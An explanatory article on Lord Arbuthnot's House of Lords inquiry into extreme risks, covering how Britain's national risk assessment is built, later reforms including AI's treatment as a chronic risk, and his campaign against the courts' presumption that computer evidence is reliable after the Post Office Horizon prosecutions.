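# Lord Arbuthnot and the House of Lords inquiry into extreme risks, including AI

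## Lord Arbuthnot, his committee and how Britain ranked its risks in 2020

James Arbuthnot, Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom, is a British Conservative politician. From October 2020 to late 2021 he chaired an inquiry by the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, into how the country assesses and prepares for catastrophes. The committee began work in the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, but it also covered solar storms, cyberattacks, biological weapons and failing infrastructure, with artificial intelligence as one of its case studies. The House of Lords published the committee's report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, on 3 December 2021.

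The inquiry centred on the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), the government's classified assessment of the most serious threats and hazards facing the country. Each danger listed in the NSRA gets a score, a planning scenario and a ministry responsible for preparing for it, so how officials compile the assessment matters a good deal for a danger as new as AI.

### A career in defence

Arbuthnot sat in the House of Commons from June 1987 to March 2015, first for Wanstead and Woodford and then for North East Hampshire. The UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* page lists him as minister for defence procurement from July 1995 to May 1997, a member of the Intelligence and Security Committee from 2001 to 2006, and chair of the Commons Defence Committee from July 2005 to April 2014. During his last four years as chair, he also sat on the joint committee of both Houses that follows national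 security strategy. He entered the Lords on 20 October 2015, according to *Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom*, his profile on TheyWorkForYou, a website that tracks British politicians. Outside defence, he is best known for his campaign on behalf of sub-postmasters whom the Post Office prosecuted on the evidence of a faulty computer system.

His other long-standing concern is the loss of electricity, above all through a solar storm. In such a storm the sun throws out radiation and charged particles. When these reach the Earth's magnetic field, they can drive large currents through long conductors such as power lines, pipelines and railway tracks. The House of Lords report has a page and a half on the blackouts that might follow in Britain and the damage to grid transformers, which could take weeks or months to repair. The country would have perhaps 12 hours' notice of the storm, but would learn its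 severity only 15 to 30 minutes before it arrived. The largest solar storm on record, the Carrington Event, happened in 1859, before power grids existed.

In a Lords debate on 12 January 2023, recorded in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, Arbuthnot said nobody would be surprised to hear him raise the subject. He explained that if the grid fails, the water supply fails because electric pumps move the water, and mobile telephones fail because the masts lose power. This is a cascading risk, meaning a failure in one system that causes failures in others. He has also asked ministers what share of the annual electricity supply comes through undersea cables, according to his TheyWorkForYou page.

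Lord Arbuthnot has professional interests in this field. In the January 2023 debate he declared that he chaired a resilience advisory company and the advisory panel of Thales UK, the British arm of a defence and aerospace group. At the time of the inquiry he had also declared a seat on the board of advisers of the Electric Infrastructure Security Council, which works on solar storms and electromagnetic pulses and paid for some of his travel and accommodation. The committee lists written evidence from an "Electricity Infrastructure Security Council", apparently the same organisation. None of this is improper, and the Lords publishes such declarations so that readers can take them into account. But it means he came to the inquiry with a settled view that Britain underrates at least one kind of disaster.

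### How the committee came about

Martin Rees, Lord Rees of Ludlow, the Astronomer Royal, proposed the inquiry. Members of the Lords can suggest subjects for temporary "special inquiry" committees, and the permanent Liaison Committee chooses among them. It had 24 proposals to choose from in 2020. The House of Lords' *Decisions Document* (2020) for the committee's meeting of 17 June lists Rees's proposal among those the members wanted to examine further, and they questioned him by video link on 13 July.

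Arbuthnot began his case with Covid-19, according to the transcript in the House of Lords' *Special inquiry committee proposals 2020-21* (2020). The National Risk Register (NRR), the public version of the NSRA, had treated pandemic influenza as a serious threat, but its 2017 edition put the toll from a new infectious disease at no more than 100 deaths. In the House of Lords press notice *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*, Arbuthnot later compared that figure with the actual toll of more than 140,000 deaths in the UK by the time his committee reported.

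Rees concluded that governments spend heavily on familiar dangers and neglect events that have not yet happened on a large scale, and that "the unfamiliar is not the same as the improbable". He estimated how much they should spend as an insurer would, multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the damage it would do to get a fair premium for protection against it. For the events he had in mind, he put that premium in the billions or tens of billions of pounds, and he called current spending "peanuts in comparison". He gave no figures for the probabilities, so the estimate is rough. His examples were breakdowns of the electricity grid, cyberattacks on the internet, accidents and terrorism with biological agents, and large releases of radiation, and did not include AI.

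The Liaison Committee's members mostly worried about overlap. Earl Howe said other committees were already working on biosecurity and the pandemic, and suggested that this one avoid Covid-19. Rees agreed and wanted to draw only one lesson from the pandemic, that the country had been underprepared. Baroness Hayter asked whether a risk register would cover a government that undermined its people's faith in democracy. Rees thought the question was important but too large for a one-year inquiry.

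The House approved the proposal on 29 July 2020, together with one for an inquiry into sport. Lord McFall, who chaired the Liaison Committee, explained the choice in the debate, recorded in Hansard's *Wednesday 29th July 2020* (2020). He said a good subject should use members' knowledge, complement the work of Commons committees, cross departmental boundaries and fit into one session of Parliament. Risk planning met all four criteria, and McFall added that it was "highly pertinent given our current circumstances".

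### Remit, members and powers

The House appointed the committee on 15 October 2020 to examine how the country assesses and plans for risks. The motion, in Hansard's *Thursday 15th October 2020* (2020), limited the subject to "disruptive national hazards" and set a deadline of 30 November 2021 for the report. In British emergency planning, a hazard is a danger without malicious intent, while a threat comes from somebody who means harm. The launch notice, the House of Lords' *Lords Committee to consider hazardous risks to the United Kingdom* (2020), gave floods, heatwaves and pandemics as examples of hazards. The committee nevertheless looked at both hazards and threats. AI could be either, since a system might fail by accident or a hostile state might misuse it.

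Arbuthnot sat with Lords Browne of Ladyton, Clement-Jones, Mair, O'Shaughnessy, Rees, Robertson of Port Ellen, Triesman and Willetts, Baronesses McGregor-Smith and Symons, and Viscount Thurso. Their declared interests were varied. Mair was an emeritus professor of civil engineering, McGregor-Smith was president of the British Chambers of Commerce, and Willetts sat on the board of the state research funder UKRI. Browne, Rees and Triesman all had ties to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which studies risks of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity could not recover, and counts AI among its subjects. The centre also sent the committee written evidence, and one of its researchers, Simon Beard, appeared as a witness. Those links may help explain why AI became a case study even though it was absent from Rees's list in July.

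A Lords select committee can investigate and recommend, but it cannot make law, spend public money or oblige ministers to follow its recommendations. The motion gave this committee power to appoint specialist advisers, meet outside Westminster, publish its evidence and "send for persons, papers and records". Members of the Commons, including ministers, still attend by choice, because a Commons standing order lets them attend a Lords committee "if the Member think fit". The quotation is from the order's 1994 wording, held in a UK Parliament archive.

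The government is expected to reply to a select committee's report but need not act on it. It has undertaken to reply within two months "when possible", according to the UK Parliament website, but often takes longer. In March 2026 the Leader of the Lords, Baroness Smith of Basildon, counted 29 Lords reports since September 2024 that the government had not answered in time, in a written reply on Parallel Parliament's *House of Lords* (2026) page. A committee set up to examine a single subject cannot press the government further, because it ceases to exist once it has reported, according to the Lords procedure guide on the UK Parliament website. Arbuthnot's did so on 3 December 2021, according to the House of Lords' *Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee* page. Any later pressure had to come from individual peers or from new bodies, such as the Select Committee on National Resilience,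 which dates from January 2026 (Hazards Forum, 2026).

### How the inquiry worked

The committee held 29 sessions of oral evidence between 25 November 2020 and 23 June 2021 and heard 85 witnesses. It issued a call for evidence with twelve questions on 23 December 2020 and received 99 written submissions. Thurso said in the 2023 debate that he thought the members had only ever met online. No Lords committee had met virtually before April 2020, according to a Liaison Committee review for the House of Lords (2020).

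The members began with central government, questioning Roger Hargreaves, director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat (the Cabinet Office unit that compiled the NSRA), and two former Government Chief Scientific Advisers. They then took AI, biosecurity, infrastructure, and the nuclear, oil and gas industries as case studies before turning to insurers, the armed forces, charities, local emergency planners and the devolved governments. Officials and experts from Singapore, Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands described how their countries prepare. In one session, the committee heard from three novelists, Robert Harris, Adrian Tchaikovsky and Peter F. Hamilton. The last witnesses included Penny Mordaunt, then Paymaster General and the minister responsible for this area, and Sir Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. David Alexander, professor of risk and disaster reduction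 at University College London, advised the committee throughout.

Experts share no single definition of an extreme risk. The House of Lords report defined extreme risks as high-impact events that would cause widespread damage to many aspects of society and "compromise the achievement of the strategic objectives set by the Government". Such events may be global, national or regional, and the harm may be loss of life, loss of value or serious damage to society. Two features of this definition matter for AI. It sets a much lower bar than existential risk, so a person can accept that AI poses an extreme risk and still think human extinction far-fetched. And although the definition refers to events, the committee explicitly included chronic risks, which build up over years. Its examples were growing resistance to antibiotics and other antimicrobial drugs, and the slow effects of climate change,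 such as the collapse of an ice sheet.

### How officials compiled the NSRA

Hargreaves told the committee that, before Covid-19, other governments had looked to the British system as a model. The system's core was the NSRA, which the Civil Contingencies Secretariat oversaw and the government renewed every two years. The 2019 edition, in force during the inquiry, contained about 130 risks at two classification levels, Official-Sensitive and Secret.

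The work began with each ministry scanning its own area of policy for dangers. For every risk it found, the ministry wrote a reasonable worst-case scenario, a version of the event somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one. Where exactly it should fall is a matter of judgement, and the ministry consulted its own chief scientific adviser, other departments, the intelligence agencies, industry and outside experts before deciding. The scenario gives planners something definite to prepare for, such as a flood of a certain depth or a power cut of a certain length, and is not a prediction.

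The scenario then went to the secretariat, which had groups of experts examine and challenge it. Once it had passed this review, it returned to the ministry, whose officials entered two scores in a standard template.

The likelihood score ran from one to five and measured the chance that the event would occur within the next two years. Officials based it on qualitative judgement, and on historical records and numerical models where they had them. The impact score also ran from one to five and measured the damage the scenario would do. It covered harm to people, economic cost, disruption of essential services, damage to the environment, effects on public behaviour, and consequences for security and international relations.

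Both scales were logarithmic, so one extra point meant ten times the likelihood or ten times the impact. Rees's insurance calculation multiplies probability by damage, which on these scales means adding the two scores. Each extra point in the total multiplies the fair premium by ten. An event with likelihood one and impact five therefore deserves about the same premium as an event with likelihood five and impact one, because it is ten thousand times less likely but does ten thousand times as much damage. As the committee described their method, the officials kept the scores separate instead of adding them, and plotted each risk on a matrix of likelihood against impact.

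Along with the scores, each entry included a note on how uncertain the assessment was and a description of what the country would need to respond and recover. The ministries' chief scientific advisers reviewed the completed templates. The whole collection then went to the Government Chief Scientific Adviser and to committees of senior officials and ministers, who signed it off. For the 2019 edition, the ministerial committee was the National Security Council's subcommittee on threats, hazards, resilience and contingencies, which the government suspended in July 2019.

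Each risk also had a Lead Government Department, whose Secretary of State had to produce plans to prevent the event, reduce its impact or respond to it, with help from other departments and the Cabinet Office. The secretariat supported the departments and played what Hargreaves called a "refereeing role", but it had no power to formally audit their plans. Local Resilience Forums, partnerships of the emergency services, councils and health bodies, received paper copies of the Official-Sensitive version and drew up risk assessments for their own areas.

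### The public register

Everybody else had the National Risk Register, which the government produced for the public, businesses and charities every two years, after each NSRA. It outlined the major risks, the kinds of emergency they could cause and what the government was doing about them, with advice for households and firms on how to prepare. A new edition came out on 18 December 2020, five days before the committee issued its call for evidence.

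For most of the inquiry, the committee did not have access to the classified assessment either. It received permission to read the Official-Sensitive version in June 2021, the month of its last hearing. The members used it to check the conclusions they had reached, and they discussed possible amendments privately with Mordaunt and then with her successor, Michael Ellis. They published nothing about its contents.

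## What the committee proposed and what governments did, 2021 to 2026

Boris Johnson's government answered the committee on 17 March 2022, three and a half months after the report came out. Its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) addresses 30 recommendations in turn. Ministers accepted nine outright and refused two. They deferred a decision on one, renaming the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, until a separate review had finished. They agreed with the "principle" of the other 18, and their responses to these ranged from describing work already in progress to promising to consider the idea.

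The committee wanted the law to require regulated operators of critical national infrastructure, such as power and water networks, to publish an audited plan for keeping their services going in an emergency. The government refused, replying that ministries already encouraged such plans and that publishing them could create security risks. It also refused to pay volunteers for days of work they missed while helping in a crisis.

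Arbuthnot told the Lords in January 2023 that neither proposal was a central theme of the report, according to Hansard. Lord Clement-Jones, who had sat on the committee, thought the lack of a duty on infrastructure operators could be "the Achilles heel of our risk planning". His concern is reasonable, because the committee worried a great deal about one failure causing others, and audited plans would have shown whether electricity and water companies were ready for that.

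The government had also published its Resilience Framework in December 2022, before that debate. The framework was a plan up to 2030 for preparing for national emergencies, based on three principles: a shared understanding of the risks, prevention rather than cure where possible, and the involvement of the whole of society. Ministers promised a head of resilience, a resilience directorate in the Cabinet Office, a training academy and an annual statement to Parliament. Arbuthnot called the framework "a good start", but he mainly complained that it was "shy about our suggestion of independent challenge" and left the Treasury's approach to spending unchanged.

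It is hard to say how much of this the committee caused. Officials had been working on the framework while the committee sat, as Arbuthnot acknowledged, and in its 2022 reply the government attributed many of the improvements to its own reviews. Lord Robertson, another member, was sceptical, recalling that the ministers and officials who gave evidence had seemed to treat the problems with little urgency. Lord Browne mentioned a letter in which Oliver Dowden, the minister in charge, acknowledged that the framework built on the committee's work. The minister who replied to the debate said that the committee and a review by the Royal Academy of Engineering had both influenced changes to the NSRA.

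### An office outside the ministries

The committee proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, a public body outside government departments, headed by a Government Chief Risk Officer. The office would set standards for resilience and audit departments against them. Its auditors would look for where a department had failed to invest and would estimate the cost of that failure. Ministers would sign off annual reports and lay them before Parliament. The office could also commission research and bring experts together to study a particular danger. A standing council of outside experts would challenge and steer it, and a digital library would hold the lessons of past exercises and emergencies.

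Some witnesses had suggested a minister for resilience or a dedicated agency instead. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet minister who had been responsible for resilience, told the committee that neither a minister nor a ministry would solve the problem. He argued that a resilience minister would be seeking money for events that had not happened, in competition with departments that could point to existing problems. To win, the minister would have to take on the Chancellor of the Exchequer and the Prime Minister, and Letwin thought nobody senior enough would ever hold the post. A ministry, he said, would be "starved of funds in just the same way for just the same reasons".

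Letwin wanted an independent body with its own Act of Parliament, which would not have to win arguments inside the Cabinet. It would keep attention on the subject, go to the media, "stir it up politically" and report each year on whether ministers had followed its recommendations. Neglect would then damage ministers politically before a disaster as well as after it. The committee accepted his case against a minister, but it asked only for a "non-departmental body" and did not specify an Act. Such a body would have no money of its own for flood defences or spare transformers. It would depend on embarrassing ministers, which works only if MPs and newspapers take an interest in a disaster that has not happened yet.

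The UK government objected because it wanted to avoid "unintentionally diminishing the accountability of those most responsible for managing risk". Presumably it feared that a ministry would take less care if somebody else was checking its plans. The example of the National Audit Office gives some reason to doubt this, since departments remain answerable for their spending after it has audited them. Ministers promised to reconsider once the Covid-19 Inquiry and a review of the government's crisis capabilities had reported.

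In the 2023 debate, recorded in Hansard, Lord Berkeley said that promise meant "We are going to carry on as before". The minister denied it, but she confirmed that the government had chosen not to create a new body and argued that Parliament's existing committees could hold departments to account. She also announced that the government had appointed a head of resilience. Rees had described this post as something the committee recommended, but a head of resilience works inside the government, whereas the Chief Risk Officer would have audited it from outside. Rees still wanted a statutory institute, as independent of ministers as the Office for Budget Responsibility or the Climate Change Committee, which could tell Parliament about "the reality or unreality" of ministers' claims.

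In 2024, the Covid-19 Inquiry also called for an independent statutory body. In a progress report on its Resilience Action Plan, the UK Government (2026) listed improvements it had made in line with the inquiry's recommendations. These included a national pandemic exercise and a stronger role for the Cabinet Office, but no statutory body.

The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (July 2025) came out of a review that the new Labour government had announced a year earlier. It aims to keep assessing how resilient the country is, to help households and businesses prepare, and to strengthen the public bodies that respond to emergencies. Under the first aim, the Cabinet Office has committed to convening panels of experts from outside government to examine preparations for the crises with the widest effects and recommend improvements. The Cabinet Office ran a pilot in December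 2025, but the government had not launched the full programme by July 2026.

These panels come closest to the audits the committee wanted. But the Cabinet Office designed the programme and decides when the panels meet, and a later government could drop them without asking Parliament.

### Money for disasters that may never happen

The committee also wanted the Treasury to change how it values prevention. Officials judge spending proposals by the Treasury's Green Book, which requires them to discount future benefits. At a yearly discount rate *r*, a benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years is worth *B*/(1 + *r*)^*t* today. If a flood barrier prevents an average of £1 million of damage every year, indefinitely, its discounted benefits add up to £1 million divided by *r*, which is about £29 million at a rate of 3.5 per cent and £100 million at 1 per cent. A barrier that costs £50 million would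 therefore be worth more than its cost only at the lower rate.

Letwin told the committee that this method does not suit rare catastrophes. The House of Lords report likewise criticised the Green Book's rates for favouring short-term gains, but proposed no alternative. Instead, the committee recommended a flexible target for resilience spending, based on the capabilities that the new office judged necessary. It also asked for a depreciation register showing which parts of the national infrastructure are wearing out.

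Discounting is probably not the main obstacle. The committee cited research in which measures against disasters saved about four times their cost on average, and some adaptations to climate change saved ten times or more. Projects with returns like those should pass a fairly strict cost-benefit test, even with future benefits discounted. Arbuthnot gave a more political explanation in the debate, saying that a Chancellor was likely to give "a dusty answer" to anyone who asked for money to be taken from schools and hospitals for an event the world has never seen.

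In 2022 the government agreed with the principle of investing in resilience and left the details to its coming strategy. The framework then stated that the Treasury would "continue to ensure" value for money in investment decisions. Arbuthnot found the wording ominous because he thought the Treasury's existing approach was the problem. The minister told Lord Mair, a civil engineer on the committee, that she did not think the government could commit to a register of infrastructure, but that she would keep the idea under review. She said each lead department was responsible for investment in its own area.

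In his closing speech, Arbuthnot returned to the register and argued that without one the government cannot know when it will need to spend. He also took up Viscount Thurso's point that "resilience implies redundancy", meaning that a prepared country pays for some capacity it may never use. He ended with the public, telling the House, "The opportunity is now; the people are ready." Elisabeth Braw, one of the committee's witnesses, thought the framework barely mentioned the public.

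By July 2026 ministers were funding particular schemes, including £3.5 million of work that year to strengthen emergency planning in five areas of England. But the UK Government progress report contains no overall target for spending on resilience.

### Ministers and Parliament

The government agreed most readily to revive a ministerial subcommittee. By March 2022 it had set up a group called National Security Ministers, and in the framework it promised another subcommittee on resilience. Browne welcomed this in the debate but asked why the government had abolished the earlier subcommittee shortly before Covid-19, and how far that had harmed its response to the pandemic. The minister did not explain the abolition in the speech.

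Ministers also accepted a yearly parliamentary debate on the NSRA. Lord Harris of Haringey, who chairs the National Preparedness Commission and had given evidence to the committee, warned that the framework's annual statement could become formulaic unless both Houses debated it. The Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister delivered the 2026 statement in July (Defence Online, 2026).

The committee had wanted a joint committee of both Houses with access to the classified assessment. The Lords has since set up its own committee, the National Resilience Committee, under Baroness Coussins. That committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) records its nineteenth evidence session, held on 9 July 2026. The witnesses included a former security minister and a former deputy national security adviser.

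### A different kind of risk assessment

The committee thought the NSRA was of limited use as a list of dangers. It proposed a "National Security Risk and Resilience Assessment", which would link each risk to emergency plans, exercises and the capabilities the country needs. Planners would start from consequences that many emergencies share, such as a loss of power, and keep a shorter list of very severe risks that need their own plans.

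The table compares the main changes the committee wanted with the government's reply and the position in 2026. The last column is based on the progress report, the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) and the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025).

| Proposal, December 2021 | Reply, March 2022 | Position, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks over five years instead of two, with yearly updates | Up to five years where possible, but two for malicious risks | Five years for non-malicious risks, two for malicious ones, with rolling updates |
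| Add a 15-year view of chronic, unpredictable, low-likelihood and very serious risks | A separate method for chronic risks, but no promise of a 15-year view | A separate analysis of 26 medium and long-term risks |
| Plot impact against vulnerability as well as against likelihood | Ministers would consider it, and show more clearly how vulnerability counts | The public register plots impact against likelihood |
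| Give several scenarios where a risk could unfold in different ways | Agreed, where this would reduce uncertainty and the response would differ | A review is considering several scenarios, with changes due from 2027 |
| Include scenarios in which one failure causes others | Exercises to explore the links between risks | A digital platform to show the effects of simultaneous risks, with its first users due in July |
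| Publish the Official-Sensitive version except where national security forbids it | Agreed to share as much as possible | "Transparent by default", with some highly sensitive areas left out |

The committee got much of what it wanted on publishing risk information. Dowden wrote in the UK Government's 2023 *National Risk Register* that officials had left information out only for a specific reason, such as national security or commercial confidentiality.

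The government has made less progress on assessing vulnerability. Arbuthnot argued that scores for likelihood and impact do not show how well the country could cope. The likelihood of an event whose timing nobody can predict, such as a severe solar storm, is partly guesswork, but engineers can still find out which transformers would fail. Officials have developed a tool that estimates how many people are especially vulnerable to certain risks, which is useful for planning but does not measure how exposed the country's systems are.

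The longer window was an improvement, but it made likelihood scores inconsistent. The government kept two years for malicious risks because it considered longer forecasts too uncertain, yet the register plots malicious and accidental risks on the same matrix. An attack with a 2.5 per cent chance of happening within two years scores three out of five for likelihood, the band from 1 to 5 per cent. If the danger stays constant, its chance over five years is about 6 per cent, and an accident with that chance scores four. The attack therefore appears less likely than an equally likely accident. An AI failure could likewise score differently depending on whether somebody caused it on purpose.

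Some members of the committee thought even five years was too short. In the debate, Rees argued that engineered viruses, massive cyberattacks, cascading infrastructure failures and accidental nuclear war were becoming more likely each year, so planners should look perhaps 20 years ahead. Clement-Jones had joined the committee hoping that it would deal with extreme and existential risks from technologies such as AI. He interrupted the minister to ask whether the government would look beyond five years, and she conceded that "the main focus is on the next five years".

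### Where AI stands in 2026

In January 2023, the minister told the Lords that the government regarded AI as a chronic risk, which "requires a different type of response" from flooding or terrorism. This is still the official position. AI entered the public register later in 2023, Tech Monitor reported.

The UK Government published its first dedicated analysis of chronic risks on 8 July 2025. According to BAE Systems' *Chronic risk in a digital age*, the analysis lists four risks under technology and cyber security: the use and capability of AI, changing cyber threats, growing reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of global technology companies.

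The latest register came out on 14 July 2026, according to the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) page. It contains 95 risks, seven of them new: a failure of digital systems, a cyberattack on data infrastructure, other disruption to data infrastructure, a cyberattack on the water supply, interference in democracy, disruption of the criminal justice system and accidental damage to the gas network. None of the seven is specifically about AI, but AI can automate cyberattacks, make them faster and allow less skilled people to launch them, according to the UK Government guide. At every update, the department responsible for a risk must show how chronic risks such as AI could make the emergency worse.

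This arrangement suits some of the harm that AI might do, but it suits a sudden accident less well. The guide defines a chronic risk as one that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life, and an acute risk as a distinct event that needs an emergency response. The UK Government progress report concentrates on the economy, jobs, deepfakes and trust in public institutions, where damage could build up over years. But if people lost control of an advanced AI system and could not regain it, they might face an emergency within hours.

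In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, did not promise an entry, but replied that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the science department's own AI risk register included loss of control. The seven additions to the national register in July did not include it. The science department may well be the right place for the technical work, but businesses and local emergency planners use the national register to decide what to prepare for.

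## Lord Arbuthnot on AI and on whether courts should trust computers

In the years after his committee reported, Lord Arbuthnot repeatedly pressed ministers on a narrower question, whether courts should assume that computers are right. Courts in England and Wales do assume this unless there is evidence to the contrary, under a rule called the presumption of computer reliability. The rule helped the Post Office to convict hundreds of sub-postmasters, who run its local branches, using figures from a faulty accounting system. Several peers now argue that AI makes the rule more dangerous, though Arbuthnot has mostly based his argument on the Post Office cases.

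### How the presumption arose

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 put the burden of proof on the party relying on a computer document. As the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out, that party had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking misuse of the computer had made the document inaccurate. It also had to show that the computer was "operating properly" at the time, or that any fault had not affected the document.

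The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal section 69 without replacing it. It thought most computer errors were either easy to spot or caused by people entering the wrong data, which section 69 did nothing to catch. Section 60 of the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999 repealed section 69 with effect from 2000.

The presumption came from judges, not from the 1999 Act. They had long assumed that instruments such as speedometers and traffic lights were working properly unless someone showed otherwise, and once section 69 was gone, they could treat computers the same way. Parliament later acknowledged this rule in section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, which requires proof that any information a person fed into a machine was accurate but does not affect "the presumption that a mechanical device has been properly set or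 calibrated".

A defendant can rebut the presumption. According to the Ministry of Justice, anyone who shows that the software may not have been working correctly shifts the burden back to the side relying on it. But the evidence needed to show this usually belongs to the computer's owner.

Lawyers and campaigners differ on whether the presumption also applies in civil cases. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out that Parliament repealed the civil equivalent of section 69 in 1995 and that no presumption took its place. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns on technology regulation, has nevertheless tried to abolish the presumption in both civil and criminal law.

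### The Post Office prosecutions

The Post Office began installing its Horizon system in 1999. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock a branch should hold, and the sub-postmaster entered the amount they counted. If the count was lower, the system showed a shortfall. The Post Office expected the sub-postmaster to make up the difference, and it could prosecute them for theft or false accounting without going through the police or the Crown Prosecution Service. According to Mayer Brown, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015.

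A sub-postmaster who suspected the software had to find a fault in a system that the Post Office owned and the technology company Fujitsu ran. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* notes that sub-postmasters were not computer experts and had no training in forensic accountancy, and that the judge in Seema Misra's trial also missed the problem. Defendants could ask for the technical records, but judges often refuse such requests when computer evidence is in dispute, according to the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies' *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020).

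Arbuthnot came to the subject through a constituent, Jo Hamilton, who ran the village shop and post office in South Warnborough, Hampshire. She pleaded guilty to false accounting after Horizon showed a shortfall of about £36,000. Arbuthnot brought together other MPs whose constituents had similar cases. Under pressure from them, the Post Office agreed in 2012 to an investigation by the forensic accountants Second Sight. The Post Office later set up a mediation scheme, but by December 2014 Arbuthnot had lost confidence in it and said so in Parliament.

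Two judgments vindicated the sub-postmasters. In *Bates v Post Office*, a civil case with 555 claimants, Mr Justice Fraser found in December 2019 that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Jo Hamilton's, in *Hamilton v Post Office* in April 2021. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or to disclose what it knew about the faults, and that the prosecutions were an abuse of process. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by statute in 2024.

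The 2021 judgment complicates the case against the presumption, because better disclosure might have prevented many of the convictions without any change in the law of evidence. If the Post Office had handed over its records of faults, defendants could have used them to rebut the presumption. Some defendants, including Hamilton, pleaded guilty, so no court tested the Horizon figures in their cases. But the presumption probably affected their decision to plead guilty, since they had little hope of proving a fault. It also let the Post Office rely on its figures without explaining how Horizon had produced them. Tighter disclosure rules alone would leave defendants dependent on the prosecutor's honesty.

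The presumption can also mislead a court when the computer almost always works. Take an invented example in which 12,000 branches each have a 1-in-10,000 chance, every month, of a false shortfall. The expected number of false shortfalls in a year is

12,000 × 12 × 1/10,000 = 14.4.

Suppose there are also 30 real thefts a year, and each one shows up as a shortfall. The share of shortfalls that are false is then 14.4/(14.4 + 30), or about 32 per cent. A branch's accounts have a 99.99 per cent chance of being free of false shortfalls in any given month, yet roughly one accused sub-postmaster in three is innocent. With 300 thefts a year instead of 30, the share would fall to about 5 per cent. So to judge a shortfall, a court needs to know how common theft is and whether other evidence points to a theft in this branch, as well as how reliable the computer is.

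### Arbuthnot's campaign in the Lords

Arbuthnot sits on the Horizon Compensation Advisory Board, which advises ministers on redress for the victims. He declared this interest at the second reading of the Data (Use and Access) Bill on 19 November 2024, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes Hansard.

By then he had already tried once to change the law. The amendment paper in UK Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* shows that he and Lord Clement-Jones signed Kidron's amendment on computer records to the previous government's data bill. The House debated the amendment on 24 April 2024, but the bill fell when Parliament dissolved for the general election.

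The same peers tried again with the new Labour government's bill. In the committee debate that December, Arbuthnot recalled that the minister now speaking for the government had herself signed the April amendment, according to Parallel Parliament. Kidron said the Ministry of Justice had been examining the issue for more than five years. Lord Tarassenko, who had written software, told the House that large systems are "never bug-free", according to Parallel Parliament. Clement-Jones argued that the amendment would only have let courts evaluate the particular evidence before them, not computers in general.

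The ministry published a call for evidence on 21 January 2025. Arbuthnot welcomed it but told Computer Weekly, the magazine that first reported on the Horizon cases, "They've got to do more than ask for evidence." He also signed another amendment to the data bill, but the bill became law later that year without ending the presumption.

His next opportunity was the Victims and Courts Bill. On 11 February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and human rights lawyer, moved an amendment to bring back section 69. Arbuthnot had signed the amendment, along with Kidron and Lord Beamish, another veteran of the Post Office campaign. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Chakrabarti argued that the presumption in effect reversed the burden of proof in some criminal cases.

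### What could replace it

The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted that the presumption "can create an enormous obstacle for defendants". In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), she objected to the breadth of section 69. Courts now receive text messages, emails, medical records, vehicle-licensing printouts and criminal records from the police computer every day. She said the criminal courts could come to a standstill if prosecutors had to prove that every device and database behind this evidence was working. She could see "a very different case" for tighter rules where a conviction depends solely or mainly on computer evidence.

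Her objection to restoring section 69 is strong, and the section might not have protected the sub-postmasters anyway. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords, then the highest court, allowed a store detective to vouch for a shop's tills because she knew how they worked. The Post Office could presumably have found a witness to vouch for Horizon in the same way.

Chakrabarti proposed a new version on 10 March, which Arbuthnot again signed. It would have abolished the presumption but let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This deals with much of the minister's objection, because most text messages and licensing records would be admitted without argument. But defendants could still raise weak challenges to delay a trial, and judges would have to decide which challenges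 were reasonable.

Another approach is to disclose faults in stages. The party relying on a computer would first hand over documents that a well-run system should already have, such as logs of known errors, records of software changes and audit reports. It would have to prove the system reliable only if those documents gave real grounds for doubt. For a system like Horizon, the first stage might have exposed the problem. But a prosecutor could defeat this scheme too by concealing its error logs, so courts would need to penalise concealment.

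In its call for evidence, the ministry has suggested limiting reform to material that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud-detection programs, and excluding material that a device merely records, such as emails and photographs. It would also exclude breathalyser readings, which is hard to justify on principle because a breathalyser calculates an alcohol level from sensor data. The reason is more likely practical, since the ministry also stressed how many driving cases rely on computer evidence.

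The Law Society, which represents solicitors, asked the ministry for clear definitions, regular reviews and disclosure, according to New Law Journal's *Computers not flawless, says Law Society* (2025). The Society had also suggested a system of assurances about software. In February, Arbuthnot asked Levitt whether such a system might allow the government to propose its own amendment, and she replied that officials were evaluating that.

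In March Arbuthnot summarised for the House a letter from Levitt about other countries' rules, as Parallel Parliament records. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. These countries were much more restrictive, he said, "and their criminal processes have not ground to a halt". The comparison weakens the argument that any stricter rule would paralyse the courts, but it does not show how thoroughly judges in those countries check an ordinary text message, which was Levitt's concern.

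### The law in December 2026

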